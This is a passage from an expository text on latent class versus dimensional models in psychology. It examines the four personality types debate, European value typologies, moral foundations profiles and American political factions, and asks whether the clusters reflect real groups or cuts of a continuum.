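The full data contain more information than the correlations. Within each class in the example, scores on one item have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the class averages are 1.5 of these standard deviations apart, which is too close to produce two humps. Averaging ten such items reduces the noise enough for two humps to appear. Only about 2% of the population with classes would average within 0.1 of the midpoint, compared with about 12% of the population on a continuum (assuming that the dimension and the noise are normally distributed).

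*On the Relation Between the Linear Factor Model and the Latent Profile Model* (Halpin and colleagues, 2011) shows that when researchers fit two normal classes to the whole distribution of scores from one normally distributed dimension, the model reproduces the variance of each item but underestimates the covariances between items. Two classes could match the correlations exactly, but only by predicting fewer people in the middle than the data contain, so the best overall fit is a compromise. Researchers can check for the leftover covariance, but in practice it is also a reason to add a third class.

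The classes' profiles can also help distinguish types from dimensions. When a model divides up a single dimension, the classes usually differ mainly in level. For example, a strict, a middling and a lenient class might all rank the same acts in the same order. Crossing profiles, like those of the two groups that judged by different features of a case, rule out a single scale but could still come from two dimensions.

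### Models that allow both

A fairer comparison includes models with classes, models with dimensions, and *factor mixture models*, hybrids in which people belong to classes but can also vary along a dimension within their class. *Comparing factor mixture modeling and conditional Gaussian mixture variational autoencoders* describes two versions. In the more restrictive one, all classes share a scale and everyone in a class has the same position on it. In the other, the classes still share a scale, but members of a class can differ in position. Researchers can relax the model further by letting the items relate to the scale differently in each class, which is closer to what De Boeck and colleagues mean by a difference in quality.

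For the children in the table above, the restrictive hybrid with two classes fits exactly as well as the ordinary two-class model, because a straight line can always join two profiles. Allowing variation within the classes lowers the BIC from 5,916 to 5,600, which is slightly better than a single dimension without classes (5,634) but not as good as two dimensions. Someone who compared the hybrid only with one dimension would have concluded that there were two classes.

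Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale tested how well such comparisons work by simulating populations with classes, dimensions or both, and fitting every kind of model to each sample. Their 2006 study used continuous, normally distributed scores. According to McCrea's (2012) summary, the AIC and a version of the BIC adjusted for sample size usually identified the correct structure. When the classes were far apart, 75 people per class were enough to choose the right model more than 95% of the time, but when the classes were closer together, it took 200 per class.

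Most questionnaires offer a few ordered answers rather than a continuous score, so in 2008 Lubke and Neale repeated part of the work with five-point and yes-or-no items. They could still tell classes from dimensions. The BIC now did best, but the criteria tended to favour too few classes because each additional class needs so many parameters. If a questionnaire has ten five-point items and each class has its own threshold for every answer, one more class adds 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 parameters. Researchers can avoid adding so many parameters by treating the answers as continuous, but *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020) finds that this choice affects how well the usual statistics recover the number of classes.

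These results are encouraging for researchers who fit all three kinds of model, but the correct model was always among the candidates, and Lubke and Neale describe the 2006 study as a best case. They also warn that a well-fitting mixture can't show whether its classes are real groups or pieces of an irregularly shaped continuum. Lubke and Miller (2014) reach a similar view of both taxometric tests and mixture models in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*. The results of both methods depend on the items, the sample and the method's assumptions, so researchers should choose a method that suits what they already know about their data.

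### How skew creates extra groups

Skew is the most common way for continuous scores to depart from a normal curve. Suppose that most people say loyalty matters a great deal to them, and a long tail of others care about it less, to varying degrees. A normal curve is symmetrical, so a single one fits these scores badly. Two curves fit better, with a tall, narrow one covering the many scores near the top and a low, wide one covering the tail. A researcher might then treat the curves as two groups and name them "loyalists" and "individualists", though there is no boundary between them.

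A larger sample makes this worse. Suppose the second curve improves the log-likelihood by only 0.01 per person and adds three parameters. With 500 people, it lowers the first term of the BIC by 10 and raises the penalty by about 19, so the single curve has the better BIC. With 5,000 people from the same population, it lowers the first term by 100 and raises the penalty by about 26, so two curves have the better BIC.

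Bayesian mixture models give a probability to each possible number of groups. Cai, Campbell and Broderick prove in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow, and the estimate keeps climbing. The result holds under mild conditions, which cover the normal distributions that researchers use most. If researchers set a maximum number of groups, the estimate typically ends up at the maximum. Miller and Harrison had already cautioned in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) that the estimate should keep climbing when a model with normal components is fitted to data that are not a mixture of normal distributions.

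The theorem also applies to populations that do contain groups. If there were three real groups, each slightly skewed, the estimate would pass three and keep rising as the sample grew. So a large number of classes is poor evidence about how many groups there are, though it isn't evidence against groups. The problem is easy to overlook because the estimate can look settled at any one sample size. When Cai and colleagues fitted such models to gene data from mouse brains and human lung tissue, the estimate seemed to settle in each analysis, but it rose as they included more data.

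### Four personality types

In the best-known recent search for personality types, *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) analysed four datasets with more than 1.5 million respondents in total and tried to screen out false clusters. They worked with the "Big Five" traits that most personality psychologists use: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each person's scores on these traits give a position in a five-dimensional space.

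The team fitted mixtures of normal distributions to these positions, and the usual criteria suggested 13 clusters, most of which the team thought were probably spurious. They measured how densely people were packed around each cluster's centre and compared this with randomised data, in which each trait kept its own distribution but was unrelated to the others (Amaral Lab, *Personality Types*, code notes). Four clusters had significantly more people around their centres than the randomised data did. *On “New” Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019) lists the four clusters' average scores in standard deviations from the mean.

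| Cluster | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Average | Within 0.60 of the mean on all five traits |
| Role model | Neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52 |
| Reserved | Openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centred | Extraversion +0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

Two of the clusters appeared fairly consistently in all four datasets, and the other two in three. The university announced the result under the headline *Personality types are real after all* (2018). Richard Robins, a personality researcher outside the team, told Scientific American that it was by far the most valid estimate yet of how people cluster, but that researchers would need other evidence to tell whether the clusters reflected anything real about people.

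The centres are close together, all within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, and Ones and Wiernik stress that people within each cluster vary a great deal. Even the role models' centre is only about 1.3 standard deviations from the average person on the four traits in the table taken together. If these traits were independent and normally distributed, 78% of people would be further from the average than that.

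Ones and Wiernik attribute the clusters to correlations between the traits. More people are high on both conscientiousness and agreeableness than on conscientiousness alone, so some combinations are more common than others without any boundary between them. They prefer the description given by William Revelle, a co-author of the study, who called the clusters "lumps in the batter".

This explanation reveals a weakness in the comparison with randomised data, because any relationship between traits could make a region look crowded. Suppose two traits are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, and there are no clusters. The density of people who score +0.7 on both traits is then 17% higher than if the traits were unrelated, and the density at the exact average is 5% higher. With more than 100,000 respondents, differences of this size are easily statistically significant. The team's trait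 scores may well have been less correlated than that, since they came from a factor analysis, but scores can depend on each other in ways that a correlation does not measure.

### The dispute over skew

Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and three colleagues reanalysed one of the four datasets and found that only 42% of its respondents fell into any of the four clusters. According to Ulm University's *New "Matters Arising" in Nature Human Behaviour*, they urged practitioners to keep measuring personality on dimensions. The original team wrote in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019) that they shared the concern about using the types in assessments too soon, but maintained that their findings were valid. They also pointed out that Freudenstein's group agreed the analysis revealed four meaningful types.

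Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on the original paper, offered a reason for the low figure. They applied the same procedure to artificial data drawn from a single skewed distribution with two traits and one peak. The best-fitting mixture had seven components, three of which passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". Only 45.5% of the artificial people belonged to one of those three, close to Freudenstein's 42%. On this account, most people fall outside the clusters because the clusters mark the edges of a skewed distribution.

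The simulation offers only a possible explanation for the four types. Katahira's group noted that the real trait scores were skewed and appeared to depend on one another, but they did not measure how much this had affected the types. They concluded that the question was still open.

In *Reply to Katahira et al.* (2019), a response to an earlier version of the commentary, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral agreed that their method can find false clusters in skewed data. They also showed that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. When they generated 145,388 artificial people from the skewed distribution and the same number from the seven-component mixture, the results looked almost identical, and a statistical test barely separated them.

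They argued, however, that skew could not explain the real data. They divided the five-dimensional space into 32 regions, according to whether a person was above or below average on each trait, and counted the respondents in each. Then they drew new scores for each trait independently from its skewed distribution and counted again. Three of the five most overcrowded regions each contained one of the types. (The fourth type is the average one, which has no region of its own.) Skew alone put far too few people in those three regions.

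This reply is less decisive than it appears, because the artificial scores were skewed but unrelated. In the published commentary, Katahira and colleagues say that false clusters require both skew and dependence between the traits. Dependence alone can also put more people in a region than independence would predict, even when there are no clusters. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.3, about 30% of people are above average on both, compared with 25% if the traits are unrelated. The counts show that the Big Five are not independent, but psychologists who favour dimensions already accept that. A stronger test would compare the real data with a continuous distribution that has the same skew and dependence, much as taxometric researchers now do with their comparison data.

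By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less about what the types are. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral do not claim that each person can or should be assigned to a type. They describe the types as structure within a system of traits, which amounts to saying that some regions on a set of dimensions are more crowded than others. This claim is much weaker than the headline, and it gives little support for replacing a person's scores with a label.

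Finding the same types in many samples does not by itself show that people fall into separate groups. Correlations between traits also recur from sample to sample, and a clustering method that divides the same elongated cloud of people will tend to put its centres in the same places. Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021), in *Personality types revisited*, reviewed 19 studies and found a well-adjusted "resilient" type in all of them, an impulsive "undercontrolled" type in 17 and an inhibited "overcontrolled" type in 16. They then applied three clustering methods to data from 22,820 Germans and arrived at five types. The number of types is less stable than the profiles. Most of the studies with under 1,000 participants found three types, while several larger studies found five and some found three. Kerber and colleagues think that a common way of checking replication biased earlier studies towards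 too few types, but a mixture model whose components have the wrong shape would also tend to find more groups in larger samples. When researchers asked for only two clusters, they got the resilient type and its opposite, which is also what cutting a single dimension in half would produce.

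## Classes of basic values in Europe

Several teams have searched for types of people in answers to Schwartz's 21 portraits in the European Social Survey, which draws new national samples every two years. Their studies are easy to compare because the questions stay the same while the statistical choices change. The number of types they report ranges from three to eight.

Researchers usually describe the types by placing them on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from conservation (tradition, conformity and security) to openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). If there are types, people should cluster at a few places on this map.

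### From six classes to five

*Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, a working paper by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, sorted 61,299 respondents from 33 countries into six classes. Some people rate every portrait highly, so the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. They then added classes until another one no longer improved the fit significantly.

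The largest class, with 38% of the population, has the mildest preferences. Its members' ratings differ from their own average by only 0.7 points on a six-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the class with the strongest preferences. Magun and his co-authors had not expected this. They suspect that many members answered with little effort, because this class spent 63 minutes on the survey's main questionnaire, while the class with the strongest preferences spent 73. The timing doesn't include the value questions, but it may reflect how carefully people answered those too.

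The classes could also come from a continuum. Four of the six lie roughly along a diagonal of the map. At one end, 9% of people strongly prefer conservation and self-transcendence. Next are the 23% who moderately prefer the same values, then the 38% with hardly any preference, and finally the 5% who lean towards openness and self-enhancement. If people are spread smoothly around a single peak, most of them will be near the middle, where preferences are mild, and a clustering method will tend to put a large class there. Real types could also have these sizes, so the shares don't show which explanation is right.

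The journal article that followed, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2016), sorts respondents from 29 countries into five classes. The researchers treated the ratings as ordered categories and added a "method factor", a continuous measure of each person's tendency to rate everything high or low. The model therefore includes a dimension as well as types, though the dimension concerns how people use the rating scale rather than what they value.

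The table shows how likely members of each class are to call a portrait "like me" or "very much like me". The figures come from *Schwartz values in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2014), a conference presentation of the five-class results.

| Class | Share of people | Being rich | Following rules | Making own decisions | Helping people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 17% | 3% | 16% | 80% | 78% |
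| Strong Social Focus | 17% | 15% | 65% | 74% | 85% |
| Weak Social Focus | 26% | 8% | 58% | 60% | 76% |
| Strong Personal Focus | 18% | 49% | 30% | 80% | 53% |
| Weak Personal Focus | 22% | 23% | 35% | 58% | 49% |

The Growth class combines openness with self-transcendence. The two Social Focus classes combine conservation with self-transcendence, and the two Personal Focus classes lean towards openness and self-enhancement. Some of these classes seem to differ in kind. For example, Growth members are much less likely than Strong Social Focus members to identify with following rules, but slightly more likely to identify with making their own decisions.

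The Strong and Weak Social Focus classes seem to differ more in degree. The strong class identifies more with each of the 21 portraits than the weak class does, even after the correction for high and low raters. The gap ranges from 2 percentage points for following traditions to 21 for trying new things, so the weak class is also less open to change. But a second dimension can express that difference too.

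The classes' shares vary widely between countries, especially for Growth. After adjusting for age, education and other background differences, Magun and colleagues estimate that 52% of people in Switzerland and 47% in Sweden belong to the Growth class, but close to 0% in Russia, Romania, Slovakia and Turkey. Using six classes, the same researchers had found members of every class in every country, although some shares were only 1% or 2%. Whether a class is completely absent from a country therefore depends partly on how the classes are defined.

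### Whether the classes recur

Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, tested whether the five classes reappeared. They fitted separate models to the 2008, 2010 and 2012 survey rounds, which had 155,467 respondents in total. The significance test favoured five classes in every round, but the BIC continued to fall as they added more classes. The profiles of matching classes were almost the same across rounds, with correlations of 0.976 to 0.997.

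They then tried a stricter test, which requires members of a class to have the same probability of giving each answer in every round. The data did not fit this model. A looser version, which fixed only the most stable answers, also fitted significantly worse than a model without such restrictions. The researchers accepted the looser version anyway, because very large samples make even trivial differences significant and the BIC rose by only about 0.01%. But a percentage is a poor guide here, because the BIC grows with the sample. Researchers normally compare absolute values, and by that standard the rise of 752 points is large. Still, the changes in the answers were small, nearly all under 10 percentage points, so it is fair to say that the same five classes reappeared in slightly different form.

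Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies". But as with the recurring personality clusters, a stable continuum could give the same result, especially since the three rounds used the same portraits in mostly the same countries. The test does show that the classes were not an accident of one sample.

### A fit that keeps improving

Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, asked whether researchers had been stopping at too few classes. They took 41,293 respondents from the 2016 round and used a factor model to turn the 21 ratings into ten scores, one for each basic value. They then fitted every number of classes from 3 to 20 by two methods, a Bayesian one and maximum likelihood. Some of the maximum likelihood results are below.

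| Classes | BIC | Entropy | p-value against one class fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 672,092 | 0.865 | – |
| 5 | 591,801 | 0.885 | <0.001 |
| 8 | 523,640 | 0.898 | <0.001 |
| 9 | 508,968 | 0.900 | 0.628 |
| 11 | 480,080 | 0.904 | <0.001 |
| 16 | 430,908 | 0.913 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 403,762 | 0.913 | 0.141 |

The team settled on eight classes for three main reasons. The ninth class was the first that did not significantly improve the fit. Eight classes also gave the best balance between similarity within classes and difference between them. Beyond about eight or nine classes, further splits did little to improve predictions of people's attitudes and opinions from class membership.

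The table is less conclusive. The significance test favours an extra class again at 11 and at 16, and the BIC is lowest at 20 classes, where the search ended. Each new class adds 11 parameters, which increases the BIC penalty by about 117 points, but the twentieth class still lowered the BIC by 5,693 points overall. The Bayesian models also kept improving up to 20 classes.

The later classes also resemble earlier ones. With three classes, one is positive about all the values, one is negative about all of them, and one is positive only about socially focused values. With eight, there are "strong" and "moderate" versions of the growth, social and personal profiles. Schmidt and colleagues measured the similarity of the two closest profiles using a correlation that ignores differences in overall level and in how pronounced the profiles are. It jumped from below 0.7 to above 0.9 at six classes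 in the Bayesian analysis and at seven in the other. From then on, at least two classes had almost the same priorities and differed mainly in how strongly or how positively they expressed them.

Cutting a continuum into pieces would produce both results. Suppose people are spread evenly along a single scale. If a model cuts the scale into four equal pieces, the variance within each piece is 1/16 of the total, and with eight pieces it is 1/64. The fit therefore keeps improving until the pieces are about as narrow as the measurement error, and in a sample of 41,293 people the BIC's penalty is too small to favour stopping much earlier. Neighbouring pieces also have similar profiles, since their members differ only in their position on the scale.

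A few real groups could also produce this pattern if their shape differs from the one the model assumes. The maximum likelihood model requires the ten scores to be unrelated within each class, but neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle tend to correlate, so the model might need several classes to cover one real group. Europe could also have more than 20 real types, although it would be odd for so many to come in strong and moderate versions.

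Habits of answering are a third possibility, and there is direct evidence that they matter. The factor scores still included people's tendency to rate everything high or low. When the team removed this tendency by subtracting each person's average, as the earlier working paper had done, they needed fewer classes. The number of types in Europe therefore depends on whether researchers treat rating everything high as a real difference between people or as a habit of using the scale.

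The comparison included only models with classes, so it left out the natural competitor, a model with dimensions and no classes. Schmidt and colleagues recommend factor mixture models, which allow both, for future work. Using 98 national samples from 2002 to 2008, Strack and Dobewall had already divided the variation in people's answers to the same 21 items into a general tendency to agree and two continuous axes, one from growth to self-protection and the other from social to personal focus. The five classes are named after these same contrasts. It is unclear whether the axes fit better than the classes, because nobody seems to have compared the two on equal terms.

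### Three extremes instead of classes

*Archetypal analysis* describes people by their distance from a few extreme profiles, without assigning anyone to a group. The method approximates each person's answers as a weighted average of the extremes, or archetypes:

answers of person n ≈ s₁ × archetype 1 + s₂ × archetype 2 + s₃ × archetype 3,

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. The archetypes are themselves weighted averages of real respondents' answers, so they stay within the range of what people actually say. With three archetypes, the population fills a triangle. Someone with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is inside it, nearest to the first corner, and someone with a weight of 1 is exactly at a corner.

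*Interpreting value changes across countries using archetypes as anchor points* applies this method to 29 countries over 20 years of the survey and finds three archetypes: Growth-focus, Self-focus and Social-focus. An earlier conference paper, *Archetypical value profiles in values research* (2018), also reports three archetypes and finds them stable from 2004 to 2014. The archetypes' names closely match those of the five classes once the strong and weak versions are merged, which supports the view that those versions differ in degree.

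A person can fall anywhere in the triangle, including far from its corners, so the archetypes don't divide people into types. Because the three weights add up to one, a person's place takes two numbers, just like a position on Schwartz's map. The archetypes are easier to describe than the two axes, and they provide fixed reference points for tracking change. The 2018 paper, for example, finds that national populations moved from openness towards conservation around the time of the global financial crisis, whereas Rudnev and colleagues saw no consistent fall in the Growth class. The results may differ because a small shift among many people would change the average weights even if few of them crossed a class boundary, but the two studies also covered different years.

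Wedenborg, Harborg and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Human Responses by Ordinal Archetypal Analysis*, applied the method to the 1,897 British respondents from the 2016 round. Three of the researchers had also worked on the eight-class study. No number of archetypes clearly fit best, so they chose four, the most that gave stable results. One archetype describes people who identify strongly with the portraits in general, and another describes people who identify with few of them, so answering habits seem to have shaped these results too.

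### The case for classes as summaries

In their conference presentation, Magun and his co-authors describe types and dimensions as complementary approaches. They argue, in part, that a class captures a whole pattern of priorities, while a score captures only one part of it. Someone who values both openness and helping others has a different outlook from someone who values openness and getting rich, but a score for openness alone would treat them as the same. This is a good argument against looking at one score at a time, but a weaker one against using a person's position on both dimensions together.

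Their argument about countries is stronger. A country where everyone has moderate priorities could have the same average on every value as one where half the people belong to a Growth class and half to a Personal Focus class, but their politics would probably be very different. Class shares would distinguish the two countries. Magun and colleagues also used class shares to measure diversity, with an index based on the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different classes. Countries ranked nearly the same whether the researchers used three, four, five or six classes, with correlations of at least 0.90. This is probably the best evidence that the classes are useful, and it doesn't depend on finding the true number of types or on there being one.

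They also argue that classes have greater predictive power. In the working paper, the combined share of the two classes most typical of northern and western Europe correlates at 0.85 with national income per person. The highest correlation for the country average of a single value or dimension is 0.84, for self-direction. The lead is small, especially since the researchers could choose which classes to combine. A fairer comparison would use several averages at once, or the share of people above some point on a dimension.

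A class that summarizes countries well can still describe one person poorly. If the nurse's assistant classified her as Weak Social Focus, it could reasonably guess her views on tradition and security, since most members of that class identify with both. But only 60% identify with making their own decisions, which is probably the value that matters most when she asks about a living will. A national estimate counts both the 60% and the other 40%, but the class label doesn't show which group the nurse is in, so her own score for self-direction would be a much better guide.

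## Classes of moral and political attitudes

Researchers have applied the same methods to the moral foundations questionnaire and to surveys about political issues. Many of the classes they report match labels people already use, such as "libertarian" or "progressive". Some of these classes, like the strong and weak value classes in Europe, may differ only in degree, even though familiar names make them easy to believe in.

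### Profiles of moral foundations

In 2009, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Craig Joseph grouped visitors to their research website by their scores on the five foundations. They reported four clusters and argued that a single left-right scale leaves out important groups. Secular liberals scored high on care and fairness and low on the rest, while social conservatives put much more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Libertarians scored fairly low on all five foundations, and a religious left scored fairly high on all five.

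Later studies found similar profiles under other names. *Beyond the Liberal–Conservative Binary* (Greenway, Jin and colleagues, 2019) studied Christian churchgoers, and *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations Emotional and Decisional Forgiveness* (Skalski-Bednarz, 2025) studied Canadians. Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira studied Portuguese adults, as described in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025). All three found "high moralists", who score high on all five foundations, and "individuators", who score high on care and fairness but low on the other three.

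| Study | Sample | Method | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Graham and Joseph | Visitors to a research website | Cluster analysis | Secular liberals, libertarians, religious left, social conservatives |
| Greenway and colleagues | 313 Christian churchgoers | Latent profile analysis | High moralists, individuators, moderates, neutrals |
| Skalski-Bednarz | 927 English-speaking Canadians | Latent profile analysis | High moralists, individuators, neutrals |
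| Costa and Moreira | 425 Portuguese adults | Cluster analysis | Individuators (38%), high moralists (26%), low moralists (20%) |

The Portuguese shares add up to only 84%. They are also weak evidence about Portugal as a whole, because participants recruited one another, 71% of them were women, and their average age was about 31.

High and low moralists differ mainly in the overall level of their scores, as people at two points on a dimension do, while individuators differ from both in the pattern of their scores. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 5, show the contrast.

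| Foundation | High moralist | Low moralist | Individuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Fairness | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Loyalty | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Authority | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Average | 4.08 | 2.58 | 2.80 |

The low moralist scores 1.5 points below the high moralist on every foundation. Subtracting each person's average from their scores makes the two profiles identical, with care at +0.32 in both. The individuator's average is close to the low moralist's, but its care score is 1.40 above its own average.

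Even this difference in pattern can be described without types. Two numbers, the overall average and the gap between the first two scores and the last three, describe all three people almost completely. The gap is 0.45 points for both moralists and 2.25 for the individuator. A list of average profiles can't show whether people cluster around three points on these two dimensions or are spread across them.

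None of the three later studies reports a class that scores high on loyalty, authority and purity but low on care and fairness, although Haidt's social conservatives come closest. A simple explanation is that most people score high on care and fairness, so their scores vary less on those two than on the other three. People would then be unevenly distributed across the five scores, and a clustering method could divide them into a few groups even if there were no gaps between the groups.

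### What the moral profiles predict

Costa and Moreira found that individuators were the most likely to be liberal, while both kinds of moralist leaned right. The high moralists were more religious and the most resistant to social change. The low moralists were also economically conservative but much less attached to religion and tradition. Dolan describes this as a divide between a religious right and a secular right.

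This finding shows that the difference in level is more than a habit of ticking high or low numbers. Removing each person's average before clustering would have hidden it. But two numbers, a person's average and the gap between their scores on the foundations, could express it as well as the three classes do. In the Portuguese sample, people with a large gap were more likely to be on the left, and among people with a small gap, those with a high average were more likely to be religious. The link to politics may not hold everywhere, since Haidt and his colleagues found a religious left whose members also scored high on all five foundations.

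Costa and Moreira also ran an analysis that did remove each person's average. In that analysis, liberals put relatively more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. These scores are good for studying priorities, but each person's scores sum to zero, so when one goes up, others must go down. A conservative could have a high relative score for loyalty because he cares a great deal about it, or because he cares less than others do about fairness.

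Greenway and colleagues let participants donate some of the money they earned in the study. Individuators gave more to a Muslim-run charity than the other profiles did, but the profiles did not differ in what they gave to Christian or secular charities, or in total. Religious fundamentalism was lowest among individuators and highest among high moralists, even though everyone in the sample attended church. These results fit the description of individuators as people whose concern depends less on group membership. They don't show a boundary between individuators and the other profiles, because donations to the Muslim charity could also rise gradually as concern for loyalty falls.

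### Political types

Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, argue that even people's views on domestic policy need at least two dimensions to describe, rather than the single left-right position that political scientists often use. One dimension covers economic questions, such as health insurance and government services, and the other covers social questions, such as abortion.

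A single score loses information because opposite positions can cancel out. Suppose a libertarian scores +1 on economic conservatism and −1 on social conservatism. A religious trade unionist might score −1 and +1, and a centrist 0 on both. All three average 0, although the first two are opposed on both scales.

Feldman and Johnston also sorted the same kind of data into classes and found six. The largest were social conservatives, consistent liberals, consistent conservatives and libertarians, according to *Ideological constraint and behavioral consistency* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and Walkowitz, 2025). *Factions and Parties in a Polarized Era* (Ensley and Morris, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents to an American election survey from 2000 were consistently liberal or consistently conservative. The remaining 60% may include both people with few settled opinions and people such as libertarians,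 whose views are quite orderly when placed on two scales.

Ensley and Morris also found six classes, which they call factions, in data from the nine presidential election years from 1992 to 2024. They used one model for all the years, so each faction is defined the same way throughout. The table shows some of the average answers. Higher numbers indicate more conservative answers, except on abortion, where they indicate more permissive ones.

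| Faction | Government-guaranteed jobs | Abortion | Aid to Black Americans | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Liberals | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Racial Liberals | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Nationalists | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Libertarians | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Conservatives | 5.9 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Several factions differ in their pattern of answers across issues. Libertarians are nearly as conservative as Conservatives on jobs but much more permissive on abortion. Racial Liberals and Nationalists give almost the same answers on jobs and abortion but differ on race.

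The factions split into two groups on affirmative action, with none averaging between 1.5 and 4.2, but the survey's format probably explains much of this gap. Interviewers ask whether people favour or oppose preferences for Black Americans in hiring, and then how strongly, so there is no middle answer. The question about aid to Black Americans uses a seven-point scale, and the factions' averages on it are spread fairly evenly, at 2.0, 3.1, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 and 6.0. The affirmative action question also separates Progressives from Liberals, and Racial Liberals from Nationalists, more clearly than any other. Some of the boundaries between factions may therefore come from how one question was worded.

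Ensley and Morris acknowledge that strict statistical criteria might favour more than six factions. They stopped at six because that was enough to study how the parties had changed, which is a sensible reason if the factions are only a summary. They mainly found that the Progressive faction has grown the most since 1992 and that Democratic voters have become more alike.

A small shift in everyone's views could produce this growth, without anyone joining a new kind of group. Suppose views on race follow a normal distribution, and the model classifies everyone more than one standard deviation to the left of the 1992 average as Progressive. If the whole population then moves left by half a standard deviation, the Progressive share rises from 16% to 31%. Ensley and Morris do find that Americans have moved left on race and culture.

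### Four German profiles and a game with money

*Ideological constraint and behavioral consistency* looks for political types among 659 German students and then tests whether the types behave differently. The students answered questions on affirmative action, immigration, gay rights, inequality, the environment and the military. Lönnqvist and his co-authors chose four profiles:

- *Progressives* (191 students, 29%) were on the left on nearly every issue.
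- *Right-Wing* students (46, or 7%) took the opposite side on nearly every issue, but were about average on gay rights.
- *Anti-gay* students (108, or 16%) strongly opposed gay rights and leaned moderately to the right on several other issues.
- *Normative* students (314, or 48%) were close to average on everything, though moderately supportive of gay rights.

The significance tests did not clearly favour any number of profiles. The researchers chose four because the information criteria dropped substantially from three profiles to four, and because four were the easiest to interpret.

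Three of the profiles lie roughly along one line, with Progressives at one end, Right-Wing students at the other and the large Normative group between them. A continuum could produce this arrangement, as it could for the European value classes. Lönnqvist and his co-authors reject the idea that the Normative group is a statistical artefact, pointing out that the data could have produced other groups, such as libertarians or people who deny climate change. They also suggest that Normative students are skilled at finding the average opinion and are, in their own way, captive to ideology.

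The evidence doesn't support such a strong reading. The absence of a libertarian class shows that few students held that combination of views strongly enough to form one, but it doesn't show whether the middle is a separate type. A class can also be average on every issue even when its members aren't. If half are slightly left on immigration and slightly right on the military, and the other half are the reverse, the class will be average on both.

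The Anti-gay profile doesn't fit on the same line, so it is a better candidate for a difference in pattern. But most of the students supported gay rights strongly, so the profile may only be the tail of a skewed distribution. Only about a third of the Anti-gay students who reported their native language were native German speakers, compared with 60% of the students overall. This suggests that the profile reflects real differences in upbringing, which could produce either a type or a gradual difference.

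To study behaviour, the researchers used a *public goods game*, in which people choose between keeping money and contributing to a group. Each student had 20 points, worth €0.20 each, and shared a project with three others. Each point given to the project paid 0.4 points to each of the four members, including the giver, so the giver lost 0.6 points and the other three gained 1.2 between them. Each student would finish with 32 points if everyone gave everything, compared with 20 if everyone gave nothing.

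Progressives gave 8.4 points on average, Normative students 7.4, Right-Wing students 6.3 and Anti-gay students 5.7. Only the difference between Progressives and Anti-gay students was statistically significant. The Right-Wing group had 46 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference involving that group.

The game is a better test of whether political attitudes matter outside a questionnaire than of whether they come in types. Contributions are highest in the Progressive profile, lower in the Normative and lowest in the Right-Wing, as a single left-right scale would predict. An earlier German study by Grünhage and Reuter used an average score across political issues and found that more liberal people were somewhat more cooperative in a similar game. To be useful here, the profiles would have to predict contributions better than such scores do.

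### Supporters and opponents of capital punishment

A yes-or-no poll on capital punishment can't show whether supporters and opponents are two kinds of people. De Boeck and colleagues' criteria suggest also asking opponents about specific cases, such as whether execution is acceptable for a terrorist who killed hundreds, a serial killer, or a robber who shot a shopkeeper. If all opponents share one firm principle, they will reject all three, apart from occasional slips that are unrelated to each other. If they are the lower part of a scale of support, some will make an exception for the terrorist, and those people will be more likely than other opponents to make one for the serial killer. A correlation among opponents' answers would therefore count against a single type.

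People's reasons can help show whether they differ in kind or only in degree. Some opponents of the death penalty believe that the state should never kill a prisoner, while others mainly fear executing an innocent person. Conclusive proof of guilt should change the second group's answer but not the first's. A yes-or-no poll counts both as opponents, although the second group may have more in common with cautious supporters. A mix is also possible, with firm abolitionists forming a tight group and everyone else varying by degree.

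### Whether "utilitarian" is a type of person

*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counted equally. Psychologists have often called people "utilitarian" based on their answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person has to die to save several others. In one such dilemma, the utilitarian answer is to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people.

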